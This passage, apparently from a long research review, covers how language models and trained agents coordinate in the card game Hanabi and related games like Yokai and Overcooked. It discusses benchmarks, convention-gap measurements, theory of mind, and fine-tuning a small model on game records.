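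For a human baseline, Ramesh and colleagues collected 80,699 results from BoardGameGeek, a site where people log the games they play. The best models scored near the lower quartile, below about three quarters of the logged games. People choose which games to log, so the average across all human games may be lower than the logged average.

Most of the best models scored lower in larger teams. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that language models may handle different team sizes better than specialised agents, whose scores fall from over 20 with two players to about 15 with five. But the specialised agents' scores come from cross-play, while the language models played with copies of themselves. In self-play, the score of R3D2, one of the specialised agents, falls much less.

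### When more information hurts

The assisted prompt raised the scores of the reasoning models, with small exceptions, and lowered those of all the others except Mistral Medium 3. The table shows the change in score from the minimal prompt, averaged over self-play with two to five players under partial scoring.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | +4.4 |
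| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | +2.9 |
| o4-mini | yes | +0.6 |
| GPT-4.1 family | no | −2.4 |
| Grok-3 | no | −3.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | no | −4.1 |

Models without a reasoning step could follow simple instructions such as always playing the safe move. When they also had to give probabilities, their answers often became confused and they lost their life tokens earlier. Some mistakes were more basic. In one game, a model played a green 5 when the green stack was at 2, on the grounds that this would add three points, even though the prompt included the rule that stacks must rise one card at a time.

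The reasoning models may have improved for reasons other than the lists of possible cards. Ramesh and colleagues had Grok-3-mini play the same five-player shuffle ten times with each of several prompts. It averaged 12.2 points with the minimal prompt and 14.5 with the *SPIN-Bench* prompt, which includes such lists. When they deleted the lists from that prompt, the average rose to 15.4. With the full assisted prompt, which asks for probabilities, the model averaged 16.1. One shuffle is limited evidence, and one 3-point game pulled down the minimal prompt's average.

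They also tried a panel of models in which each member had its own task, such as finding safe discards, and another model made the final choice. In two-player games, one member tried to infer the partner's intentions from earlier moves. One of these games reached 23 points, but a few ended below 10, so the researchers removed that member from the panel for two-player games.

### Keeping track without help

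Only four models played with the memory prompt, and all scored lower on average than with the assisted prompt. The drop was about 1.2 points for o3, 2.1 for Grok-3-mini and 3.7 for both o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

To see whether poor notes were to blame, Ramesh and colleagues had o4-mini compare the notes from five-player games with the program's correct deductions. Grok-3-mini's notes got an overall rating of 0.46 and o4-mini's own notes 0.25. Grok-3-mini also scores higher in the game, averaging 14.9 with the memory prompt compared with 11.3 for o4-mini. Because o4-mini makes many errors in its own notes, it may not be a dependable judge, though it was given the correct deductions.

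### Training a small model on the records

Ramesh and colleagues released two collections of their models' games. HanabiLogs contains 1,520 games with the models' written reasoning, and HanabiRewards contains 560 games in which a model rated every available move from −1 to 1.

They used these to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network), compared with 671 billion in DeepSeek-R1. They trained one version to imitate the answers of o3 and Grok-3-mini, and another with reinforcement learning. The latter wrote 16 answers for each recorded position, and training favoured the answers whose moves o3 had rated higher.

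The table shows self-play scores averaged over teams of two to five players, under partial scoring. For each team size, the researchers used five shuffles that had not appeared in the training games.

| Version of the 4-billion-parameter model | Assisted prompt | Memory prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| After imitation | 5.8 | – |
| After reinforcement learning | 12.3 | 8.3 |

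After reinforcement learning, the small model scored about 4 points higher than GPT-4.1 with the assisted prompt and about 3 points lower than o4-mini with either prompt. These gaps are approximate because GPT-4.1 and o4-mini played with different deck shuffles than the small model did.

On the first turn of one game, all the stacks were empty and the model's partner held a yellow 1 and a white 1. Before imitation training, the model concluded that nobody could play a card until a stack existed, and it hinted 3s. After training, it hinted 1s and the partner played one. Imitation also made the model overconfident at times, which ended some four- and five-player games early.

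Ramesh and colleagues point out that this model needed only 160 recorded games, while MAPPO, the self-play method, averaged at most 6.4 points during 256,000 games of training. This shows that a pretrained model can quickly reach mediocre play when guided by a stronger model's ratings. After far longer training, however, MAPPO agents average 23 to 24 points.

### Mixed teams

Ramesh and colleagues also tested teams in which one player was Grok-3-mini and the rest were o4-mini. With the memory prompt and partial scoring, these mixed teams scored between the two models' self-play averages. In five-player games, the Grok-3-mini player raised the score by about 1.7 points.

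By contrast, two strong agents trained by self-play, such as SAD agents, can score close to zero together because they use incompatible codes. Language models learn largely from human-written text, which probably gives them similar ideas about what a hint means. Replacing one language model with another may therefore change a teammate's skill without changing how the team communicates.

Language models may also have few conventions that could clash. Off-belief agents at level 1 average almost 21 points in two-player games using only the literal content of hints. A team that averages 11 to 15 points is failing to use much of that content, so a missing convention is probably not its main problem. Ramesh and colleagues call their evidence preliminary because it comes from one pair of models.

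### Newer models as strangers

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on small cooperative games and a reduced version of Hanabi. In one game, two agents must pass each other in a tunnel too narrow for both. In another, they cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. The prompts stated that each model would play with independently developed partners.

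Some models chose each move after reading a description of the position. Others wrote a program in advance that contained a policy for every player. The program writers were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2.

Both kinds of agent had trouble with the lamp game from the off-belief learning paper, where Ana's safe choice is to show Ben the cat or dog for 5 points instead of signalling with the lamp. Programs averaged 9.75 points when one program played both roles, but −0.51 when programs written by different models played together. Among the models that chose moves directly, Gemini 3 Pro switched on the lamp for a cat, while GPT-5.2 took the light to mean a dog. Each justified its choice as the usual or natural one.

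Rewording a game could change the models' choices even when the rewards stayed the same. Many programs matched signals to meanings in alphabetical order. Two programs that follow this rule in different languages can match the same signal to different meanings, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English, but "Katze" (cat) comes after "Hund" (dog) in German.

The reduced version of Hanabi has three colours, ranks from 1 to 3, three information tokens and one life. The maximum score is 9 points, and a team that loses its life scores zero. In two-player cross-play, the language models scored well below the 7.7 points that agents trained with reinforcement learning have reached. The smaller models did worse than the larger ones.

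Hayler and colleagues trace most of the failures to conventions that only one partner assumed. In one game, the yellow stack was at 1 and the others were empty. GPT-5.2 held two 1s, a useless yellow one that an earlier hint had already marked as a 1 and a red one it had just drawn. Gemini 3 Pro hinted 1s to point out the red one. GPT-5.2 assumed that a partner would never hint useless cards, so it concluded that both 1s were playable and played the older one. The team lost its only life and scored zero.

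GPT-5.2 assumed the good touch rule, a convention from human play, but combined it with a different rule about order from the one H-Group players use. An H-Group player would have applied the hint to the newly drawn red 1 and played that card. Gemini 3 Pro expected neither the good touch rule nor GPT-5.2's rule about order.

This is consistent with the smoother results in mixed teams of Grok-3-mini and o4-mini. Those teams had three lives and kept their points after losing all three, so a single misunderstanding lowered their scores much less.

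Hayler and colleagues name three likely causes of failure across their games: the models understand the coordination problem poorly, overlook that they share no convention with their partner, and reason badly about how the partner will interpret a move. The experiments can't distinguish between these causes.

Newer models are not consistently better. The table shows how often three of them, playing Ana in the lamp game, let Ben see the pet.

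| Model (2026) | Low reasoning effort | High reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 49% |

The older GPT-5.2 did so about 75 per cent of the time. These figures measure one decision in a very small game, so they can't predict a Hanabi score. The averages of 15 to 18 points in full Hanabi come from 2025 models, so they are a poor guide to what the newest models could score.

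### Telling agents which convention to use

Hayler and colleagues tried to give partners a shared convention by adding the same short instruction to every agent's prompt, telling it to avoid any signal that an equally good alternative could replace. In the lamp game, all pairings of four models then scored the safe 5 points in every test game. In the reduced Hanabi, neither this instruction nor one that a program had discovered raised the scores. Hanabi has no comparable move that is always safe, which may be why general advice helps less there.

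A more specific instruction can name the convention itself, as the written H-Group rules did for DeepSeek-R1 in the tests with human proxies.

Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, used written instructions to guide the training of a reinforcement learning agent. According to Ramesh and colleagues, a language model interprets a person's instruction and supplies a prior, a set of initial preferences among moves. The prior guides the smaller agent towards conventions that people can use.

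Suppose Ana can point out Ben's playable red 3 by colour or by rank, and a team could average 24 points with either convention. Because the scores are equal, ordinary self-play settles on one by chance. If the instruction says to use colour hints for playable cards, the language model might give the colour hint a preference of 80 per cent and the rank hint 20 per cent. Even a mild preference can break the tie and lead training to settle on colour hints.

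A different instruction could produce an agent that uses rank hints. Agents that hint by rank can do very badly with partners that hint by colour, but with instructed reinforcement learning, the person who writes the instruction knows in advance which kind of hint to expect. The language model only has to recognise which moves fit the instruction. The smaller agent can learn the rest from the score, so the language model doesn't have to play Hanabi well itself.

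## Does good Hanabi play require theory of mind?

Partners who share a prearranged code can play Hanabi almost perfectly without guessing each other's intentions. For play with strangers the answer is less clear, partly because "theory of mind" covers several abilities. Three of them matter in Hanabi:

| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Tracking what a partner knows | Ana doesn't point out Ben's 1s again, because he already knows which cards they are. |
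| Inferring why a partner moved | Ben plays a card he knows only to be red, because Ana would hardly have spent a token on it otherwise. |
| Reasoning about what a partner expects one to infer | In a finesse, Ben plays a card that no hint has pointed at, because Ana must have expected him to work out that he has it. |

Bard and colleagues see evidence of theory of mind in how experienced players write about their conventions. The explanations often refer to what other players believe and intend, such as why a teammate gave a certain hint. But a player can memorise a convention and ignore the explanation.

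Bard and colleagues also found it suggestive that BAD, which calculates a public belief, was the best two-player learning agent in 2019. MAPPO has since done about as well without calculating beliefs explicitly, though its network may have learned to track something similar.

### Early evidence that inferring intentions helps

Osawa (2015), in *Solving hanabi*, used the game to study how people adjust their behaviour to others' reactions. In his two-player simulations, one fixed strategy could repeat information that the partner already had, and it averaged 10.97 points in self-play. Another kept track of what the partner had been told and averaged 14.53. Both play only cards that are certain to fit, so each should get the same score under strict and partial scoring. The 3.6-point difference suggests how much a simple record of the partner's knowledge can help.

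Another strategy estimated the player's own cards from the partner's behaviour by simulating the game from the partner's viewpoint. In *Estimation of Own State by Opponent's Behavior in Cooperative Game Hanabi*, Osawa reports that it scored higher than the strategy without this simulation and came close to the average human score. Inferring the reasons for a partner's moves therefore helped, but the simulation needs a model of how the partner chooses moves, which is easier to supply when the partner is another copy of the program.

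In *Implicit Communication of Actionable Information in Human-AI teams*, Liang, Proft and colleagues (2019) tested a related idea with people. One agent chose hints for what they would imply, and another chose hints that reduced uncertainty as much as possible. According to Fukushima and colleagues' summary of the 246 completed surveys, 41 per cent of participants paired with the first agent thought it was human, compared with 24 per cent for the second.

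This shows that people notice when hints carry implied meanings. It's weaker evidence that theory of mind improves play, because the question was about people's impressions of the agent.

### The objection from prearranged codes

The bot WTFWThat averages 24.89 points in five-player self-play under strict scoring, using a hat-guessing code. To decode a hint, each player has to know which hands the hinter can see and what everyone knows about the cards. Players therefore have to track knowledge, but they don't have to infer why the hinter chose a hint or what the hinter expected others to conclude, because the programmer set the meaning of hints in advance.

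The usual reply is that the code works only with partners who know it. A player paired with a stranger has to work out what the stranger's hints mean, and theory of mind should help with that. Bard and colleagues proposed their ad hoc test partly for this reason.

The reply limits the objection but doesn't show that strangers need theory of mind to play well together. In the 2018 competition, an agent with a fixed list of rules scored almost as high with hidden partners as one that tried to identify each partner's policy. Off-belief learning did best with human proxies in two-player games, even though its agents don't change how they interpret hints after training.

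The dispute is partly about terminology. Walton-Rivers and colleagues use the term agent modelling for taking others' likely behaviour into account when choosing one's own actions. A program can do this with a table of probable moves, without representing beliefs or intentions. Such a program would not clearly have theory of mind as Bard and colleagues define it, because their definition requires reasoning about mental states.

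### Measuring what hints imply

Fukushima and colleagues avoid this question of definition by measuring how much better players do than the literal content of hints would allow. They call their measure the convention gap:

convention gap = expected failure rate − actual failure rate

To find the expected rate, they consider every hand a player could hold, given the hints so far and the cards in view, and calculate the probability that the chosen card doesn't fit. In the earlier example of a card that is red or blue and ranks from 2 to 5, the probability of failure is five in eight, or 62.5 per cent. If players in such positions failed only 10 per cent of the time, the gap would be 52.5 percentage points.

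Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games under three conditions:

- The shuffle is fair.
- The player uses only what they have seen and been told in the game.
- The partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content.

The last condition holds if the partner picks one of Ben's cards at random and names its colour or rank, but not if the partner prefers to hint playable cards. In a simulation of about two million plays that met all three conditions, the gap was −0.01 percentage points, so the calculation seems to work as intended.

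The table shows results for two-player games. The data for human pairs come from Hanab Live, and the data for games with AI partners come from the 2017 study by Eger and colleagues. The off-belief agents played with copies of themselves.

| Who played the cards | Plays | Expected failures | Actual failures | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
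| People with AI partners | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Rule-based agents with each other | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 22,791 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 24,204 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 24,538 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24,731 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| Off-belief, level 5 | 24,871 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

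Judged by the literal content of hints, off-belief agents take more risks at higher levels than at level 1, but they fail less often. The rule-based agents mostly avoid risk. The card was certain to fit in 82 per cent of their plays, so those plays could not produce a gap.

When people played with AI partners, the gap depended on how the partner chose its hints. It was 24.1 points with Eger's full version, which gives hints to prompt particular moves and treats the hints it receives as requests, and 6.2 points with Outer, whose hints only add to its partner's knowledge. The expected failure rates were similar, but people's plays failed 14.4 per cent of the time with the full version and 34.4 per cent with Outer. Differences between participants can't explain the result, because all 22 people who played at least three games with each of these agents had a larger gap with the full version.

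### What the gap says about the player

A positive gap shows that the partner's choices contained extra information, provided the shuffle was fair and the player had no outside help. It doesn't show that the player worked out the partner's intentions. In one simulation, a program that simply played the card a hint pointed to had a gap of 15.5 points when its partner hinted playable cards.

Fukushima and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in the choices of human pairs. The cards people played failed 5.3 per cent of the time, compared with 15.6 per cent if they had played whichever card looked safest from the literal content of the hints. People evidently used something besides literal content, because they did better with cards that looked riskier on average. The timing of hints helped predict which card they would play, but they did not just play the most recently hinted card, which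 would have failed 26.7 per cent of the time.

These players could still have been following conventions they had learned, and the records don't rule out chat or other outside information.

### Which conventions people and agents use

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, used the same human games and off-belief agents to break the gap down by situation. They found almost the same pattern (correlation of 0.97) when they repeated the human analysis on 1,752 games from the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, but both collections of games come from the same community.

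For the level 5 agents, about three quarters of the gap comes from one situation, in which a partner gives a colour hint and the agent immediately plays a card the hint points at. The literal content of the hints implies that these plays should fail 41.1 per cent of the time, but only 0.8 per cent do. Most of what these agents convey beyond literal content therefore seems to come from one rule, that a colour hint marks a playable card. People do about as well in the same situation.

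The largest difference appears when a hint points at one card and the player immediately plays another. On 193 occasions just after a colour hint, human pairs played a card that no hint had pointed at. These plays should have failed 69.6 per cent of the time, but only 5.7 per cent did, a gap of 63.9 percentage points. Level 5 agents rarely make such plays, and their gap is only 6.1 points.

Fukushima and Puphal recognise the finesse in this pattern. These players had probably learned the finesse from the published conventions, which weakens what otherwise looks like the strongest evidence that people reason about what a partner expects them to infer. Players who already share conventions don't have to work them out from each other's moves, and even pairs who were nearly strangers had a gap of 22.1 points, compared with 26.6 for pairs with five or more games together in the collection.

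The two researchers also tried to estimate how many steps of reasoning about a partner's reasoning would explain the human games, but they could not determine a number with their model. In the situations that both people and agents faced, human play was not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2.

### Blocking a convention

Fukushima and Puphal tested how much the agents depend on their conventions by forbidding certain plays and making the agents take their next-best move instead. The level 5 agents averaged 24.10 points in two-player self-play, probably under strict scoring. When they blocked immediate responses to colour hints, the average fell by 2.03 points to 22.07. Many of the blocked plays came later, so the hints still had much of their effect. When the agents could never play cards that only colour hints had pointed at, the average fell by 5.77 points.

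Blocking the eight conventions that contributed most to the gap lowered the score by a total of 0.77 points when they were blocked one at a time, but by 1.84 when they were blocked together. With only one convention blocked, the agents could often pass on the information in another way, so a convention can contribute a lot to the gap without being indispensable.

Reading meaning into a partner's hints can also lower the score. A level 5 agent averages 19.33 points with a level 1 partner, less than the 21.09 that two level 1 agents average. When the level 5 agent plays a card immediately after a colour hint from this partner, the play fails 13.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent in self-play. It keeps treating the hints as requests to play, although its partner doesn't use them that way. A person who noticed the failures could stop interpreting the hints as requests.

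### Asking language models what they infer

Language models can state their inferences, so researchers can compare what one player meant with what another understood. *LLM-Hanabi* made this comparison in 2025 with 14 models in five-player games. Whenever a player gave a hint, the benchmark collected three statements: the hinter's reason for giving it, the recipient's interpretation of that reason, and the hinter's prediction of how the recipient would interpret it.

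Another language model then rated how well the statements agreed. The first-order score compares the recipient's interpretation with the hinter's reason, and the second-order score compares the hinter's prediction with the recipient's interpretation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 87 and 68 out of 100, respectively. All 14 models were better at interpreting hints than at predicting how others would interpret them.

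Models with higher first-order scores tended to play better (correlation of 0.76). The correlation for second-order scores was 0.58, and the paper concludes that interpreting a partner matters more than predicting the partner's interpretation. However, both correlations are based on 14 averages, so the difference could be due to chance. More capable models may also be better at both the game and the written answers, without one causing the other.

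The models also played badly. In self-play games, apparently under partial scoring, DeepSeek-R1 had the best average, 30 on a 100-point scale, or 7.5 of Hanabi's 25 points. The correlations therefore come from weak players and may not hold among strong ones.

### Giving a model the beliefs

*Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph* (Sun, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gave models a written graph of what each player knows and what players believe about each other's knowledge. If a model fails because it can't work out these beliefs, the graph should help.

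This was tested in six short scenarios. The graph changed the results in only one, which was based on a finesse. In that scenario, the model has a hinted green card that it shouldn't play yet. The table shows how often Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, the weakest model tested, chose correctly.

| Graph in the prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 80% |
| None | 10% |
| Outdated | 12.5% |
| False | 4.2% |

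The paper reports 20 trials per condition, but 20 trials can't produce results of 12.5 or 4.2 per cent. More seriously, the accurate graph includes the words "Do not play card 3", as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, so the model may simply have followed that instruction. The scenario also treats "wait" as the correct move, but Hanabi doesn't allow players to pass.

The stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash chose correctly about 20 per cent of the time, with or without the graph. It always chose correctly when given three moves that a separate planning program had ranked, but the planner had already done much of the reasoning.

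In full games, written conventions seemed to help more than extra information about beliefs. Removing the transcript of earlier moves raised the average score from 2.8 points to 4.2, and adding conventions raised it to 6.4. A version that had conventions and also tracked the partner's knowledge averaged only 3.9. These were probably two-player self-play games under partial scoring. The 6.4 average comes from just five games, so this is only weak evidence that conventions matter more.

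### Does stated reasoning drive the move?

A model can describe a hint correctly and still play badly. In *LLM-Hanabi*, Llama 3.3 70B had a first-order score of 82 but averaged only 1.8 of 25 points. Qwen3-30B had a lower first-order score, 73, but averaged 4.9. The benchmark rates whether players' statements agree with each other, not whether the statements determine their moves.

Sun and colleagues give an example of a correct move made for a doubtful reason. Gemini 2.5 Flash decides to wait because the hint is "consistent with" the hinter holding the green 2. But the hinter can't see their own cards, so this reasoning makes sense only if they had already learned about the green 2 in some other way.

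Llama 3.1 70B shows the problem more clearly. Without help from the planner, it correctly waited in all 20 trials. When given the planner's ranking, which also recommended waiting, it played the card in 18 of 20 trials. Its stated reason in a sample answer was that the hint was "a direct play signal". The model had received the same hint in the trials where it waited, so the hint can't explain the change.

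Changing what a player knows and watching its moves is a better test than asking it to explain them. The false graph made Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite choose wrongly almost every time, which supports its explanation that it relied on the graph. Fukushima and colleagues suggest testing people by swapping their partners. For example, Ben could play with Ana and then with a partner he knows picks hints at random. If he reasons about intentions, he should stop reading extra meaning into the hints, but if he follows a fixed rule, he'll keep playing the cards they point at.

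## Do the lessons of Hanabi hold outside the card game?

Several training methods from Hanabi research have worked in other games, though often with weaker results. The research's findings about cooperation hold best in games where partners know different things. There is little evidence on whether agents that score well at Hanabi would be good partners in other work.

### Methods that moved between games

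Researchers have applied ideas from Hanabi to other games and vice versa. The three most relevant here are Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen; Diplomacy, a board game of alliances between rival powers; and Yokai, a cooperative game about sorting face-down cards.

| Method | Earlier use | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to a clone of human players | Overcooked, 2019 | Hanabi, 2022 and 2025 |
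| Fictitious co-play | Overcooked, 2021 | Hanabi, 2025 |
| Penalty for straying from human play | Diplomacy, 2021 | Hanabi, 2022 and 2025; simulated driving, 2024 |
| Other-play | Hanabi, 2020 | A harder version of Overcooked, 2025; Yokai, 2026 |
| Off-belief learning | Hanabi, 2021 | Yokai, 2026 |

Researchers have also used the penalty for straying from human play outside Hanabi. They tested piKL, the search method that stays close to a human model, in Diplomacy before Hu and colleagues built piKL3 for Hanabi. Diplomacy players compete with each other, so the method doesn't depend on a single shared goal. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* reports that Cornelisse and Vinitsky extended the idea to driving in 2024. The challenge's organisers then drew on that work when they trained their Hanabi proxies.

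Other-play and off-belief learning did much worse in Yokai than in Hanabi. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues chose Yokai for *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (2026) because agents from separate training runs now play two-player Hanabi almost as well together as with their own copies. They cite Forkel and colleagues (2026), whose agents average 24.48 in self-play and 24.47 in cross-play, probably under strict scoring. Forkel's method, high-entropy training, rewards agents for keeping their choices varied, which discourages them from settling on one of several equally good codes.

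In the small version of Yokai, nine cards of three colours lie face down. On each turn, a player privately looks at two of them, moves one, and then reveals a new hint card or places one. A hint card shows one or more colours, and the player may put it on any card that has no hint yet, even one of a different colour. The players win if all cards of the same colour end up connected. They can end the game early for a much higher score, but they lose if they end it too soon. A two-player team that never ends early and uses every hint correctly gets 4 points out of a theoretical maximum of 20.

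The table shows two-player averages over 12 training runs per method. The agents could always see the colours of cards they had already looked at.

| Training (2026) | Self-play | Cross-play | Early endings that won in cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 7.5 | 1.6 | 50% |
| High-entropy | 7.5 | 4.1 | 69% |
| Other-play | 6.6 | 4.8 | 83% |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 78% |

Ruhdorfer and colleagues conclude that the ranking of the methods reverses between Hanabi and Yokai. In Hanabi, high-entropy training does best in cross-play, followed by off-belief learning and then other-play. In Yokai, other-play clearly beats off-belief learning, but its 0.7-point lead over high-entropy training is smaller than the standard error of the latter's score (0.8). Off-belief learning also scores low in self-play there, so part of its problem is learning Yokai at all.

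The rules of Yokai explain some of this. Off-belief learning starts by interpreting each hint as if a random player had given it. In Hanabi such a hint is still true, because the rules forbid false ones. In Yokai, randomly placed hints give a partner no information about the cards underneath, so the method has much less literal information to start from. A Yokai turn also has several steps, so in a two-player game the program must simulate eight moves to reach the same player's next turn, compared with two in Hanabi.

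Other-play also had to be changed for Yokai. Relabelling the colours is enough in Hanabi, but Yokai agents can also develop conventions about space, such as collecting blue cards on the left, so Ruhdorfer and colleagues rotated the grid as well. Agents trained with only the colours relabelled averaged 7.6 in self-play and 2.1 in cross-play. Rotating only the grid raised the cross-play average to 4.8, as good as with both changes. Other-play requires the programmer to know which symmetries matter, and experience with Hanabi would have suggested colour rather than rotation.

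In some tasks, relabelling is not enough. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two players must pick the same card out of five. Each sees the cards in a different order and with different colours, so no card stands out as the 0.9 lever did in the earlier lever game. Other-play agents match only by chance, one time in five.

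Benintendi and colleagues let each agent see where its partner's attention was on the previous step, much as people follow each other's gaze. This improved cross-play in Hanabi, in a foraging game and in a cooking task where only one cook knows the recipe. The comparison with plain other-play agents isn't quite even, because those agents don't get this extra information, which Hanabi players aren't supposed to have either.

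### Why Overcooked agents fail with strangers

Self-play agents also do badly with strangers in Overcooked, but often for a different reason. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a variant of the lamp game, in which Ana sees a cat or a dog and Ben has to guess which. In the variant, Ana presses any one of several buttons and a numbered bulb lights up. Whichever button she presses, Ben can tell which pet she saw from whether the number is odd or even.

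Ana and Ben don't need a convention here, because the signal is always correct. Self-play agents still fail with strangers, because each Ben has seen only the bulbs switched on by the buttons his own Ana favours and hasn't learned how to respond when a different bulb lights up. A Ben who trained with an Ana pressing buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

Gessler and colleagues trained twenty agents to find out how much of Overcooked's difficulty is of this kind. Ten used ordinary self-play, and ten started their practice games from a wider range of positions. The researchers collected these positions from games between agents from different runs, but each agent still practised only with copies of itself. The table shows average two-player scores in Overcooked's five standard kitchens.

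| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Ordinary cross-play | Self-play, more positions | Cross-play, more positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In two kitchens, strangers had no trouble to begin with. In Forced Coordination, practice from more positions removed nearly all of the loss. Gessler and colleagues overstate the result when they say that it nearly closes the gap in every kitchen, because strangers still score about a quarter less than copies in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The remaining gap could come from clashing habits, such as which way round to walk. The training runs also weren't fully independent, because each agent practised from positions that the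 others had helped to produce. Even so, unfamiliar positions account for a large part of the problem.

In Hanabi, separately trained agents often give the same hint different meanings, and an agent wouldn't learn which meaning a new partner uses by practicing more from unusual positions.

### Fictitious co-play in both games

This difference may explain why fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with partners of varying skill, has worked better in Overcooked than in Hanabi. Siu and colleagues describe it as effective with people in Overcooked, but it did poorly with human proxies in Hanabi.

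In the original Overcooked, both players see the whole kitchen, so neither needs information from the other. An agent that has played with both clumsy partners, who leave plates in odd places, and skilled ones, who work fast, is ready for most of what a new partner might do. A partner who puts an onion in the pot also helps, whatever they meant by it.

A Hanabi player has to interpret hints, and each training partner could have its own code for them. Exposure to different codes doesn't teach an agent the H-Group conventions that the proxies follow. If the partners' codes contradict each other, the agent may learn to ignore parts of hints that an H-Group player would use.

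The organisers suggest that methods based on groups of partners may not coordinate reliably in games with hidden information. Their evidence from the proxies is weak, because they had the resources for only one training run. Games with real people give the suggestion some support. Siu and colleagues note that Any-Play's training resembles fictitious co-play, and Any-Play also did worse with people than off-belief learning did.

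Gessler and colleagues then added hidden information to Overcooked. In OvercookedV2, cooks see only part of the kitchen, and in some layouts only one of them can see the recipe. Practice from more positions was no longer enough. Other-play helped in some layouts, but every method they tried had trouble in many, especially those where partners have to agree on a signal during the game. This agrees with Nekoei and colleagues' finding that Hanabi agents adapt very slowly to unfamiliar partners.

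The findings from Hanabi seem to apply to a cooking game when one cook needs to learn something from the other's actions, but they are a poor guide to games where all players can see everything.

### What a language model gained from Hanabi

Most Hanabi agents can't perform other tasks because their networks accept only Hanabi positions and produce only Hanabi moves. Language models don't have this restriction, so researchers can train one on Hanabi and test it on something else.

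Ramesh and colleagues did this with their 4-billion-parameter model after training it with reinforcement learning on rated Hanabi moves, which more than doubled its score in the game. The table compares the model before and after that training. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group guessing, first 200 games | 61.0 | 73.0 | +12.0 |
| Group guessing, second 200 games | 60.5 | 71.5 | +11.0 |
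| Order of events, 64,000-token texts | 84.0 | 85.6 | +1.6 |
| Order of events, 128,000-token texts | 62.6 | 66.8 | +4.2 |
| Order of events, 800,000-token texts | 37.2 | 43.6 | +6.4 |
| Following instructions, average | 30.9 | 31.5 | +0.6 |
| Competition mathematics, average | 48.7 | 50.0 | +1.3 |

In the guessing game, ten copies of the model each name a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target within 50 rounds. The players don't see each other's guesses or know how many players there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

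Suppose the target is 53 and all ten players say 5. The total is 50, which is too low. If they all move up to 6, the total is 60, which is too high. To reach 53, three players have to say 6 while seven stay at 5, and nobody can arrange this.

The improvement is probably real, because in each set of games it is more than twice its standard error, if the games are independent. But it doesn't have to come from better reasoning about teammates. A player can do well by making smaller changes after each overshoot, and copies of a model may find the right mix because their answers vary by chance. The training could have affected the size of those changes or the variation in answers.

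The 6.4-point gain in temporal reasoning is the largest of three on the same test, which has questions with six possible answers. Ramesh and colleagues think the model improved because some of its training prompts required it to track a Hanabi game from turn to turn. This is plausible, but a search program picked out relevant passages for the model, so it didn't have to work from the whole text. The test also involves no partner. If Hanabi training did improve the model's memory for events, it taught a useful skill that has little to do with cooperation.

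The main weakness is the control. Ramesh and colleagues compare the trained model with the same model without the extra training, so they can't separate the effect of Hanabi from that of reinforcement learning in general. The training also rewarded clear choices in a fixed format, which could help in many tests. A better control would be a copy of the model trained for as long on rated moves from a single-player game. If that copy improved just as much at group guessing, Hanabi's cooperative side would not be the cause.

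### Does a high score identify a good partner elsewhere?

Even within Hanabi, the score that a person and an agent reach together does little to predict how the person rates the agent. Siu and colleagues expected measurable behaviour to matter more in Hanabi than elsewhere, because the game removes many other things that could affect people's opinions, such as tone of voice or explanations. Since no measure predicted the ratings well, they doubt that anyone will find a single training reward that makes agents good partners in freer settings.

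This argument could also support the opposite conclusion. People might care more about results in a job where those results depend less on luck and last longer. They might also lose less trust in a partner that can explain an odd decision.

Siu and colleagues found that people dislike moves that look plainly worse than an available alternative, and they expect this to hold outside Hanabi. They mention a famous case from Go. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo made a move that looked like a mistake but later turned out to be decisive. AlphaGo had no teammate whose trust the move could hurt, but in a cooperative game, a partner who saw such a move might stop relying on the agent before the move's benefit became clear.

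To test whether Hanabi scores predict anything outside the game, researchers could have the same people work with the same agents in Hanabi and in another task. The study by Siu and colleagues covered only Hanabi, so their expectations about other tasks remain hypotheses.

### Is Hanabi too narrow?

Critics object to several features of the game, and some of these matter more than others.

Everyone at a Hanabi table knows the rules and knows that the others know them, whereas people who work together outside the game often have different ideas of what the task is. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (2024) studies agents that don't have common knowledge of the game they are playing. The rules of Hanabi also stay the same from one game to the next. The organisers of the proxy challenge suggest adding variants, such as those with rainbow cards, to see whether agents can generalise.

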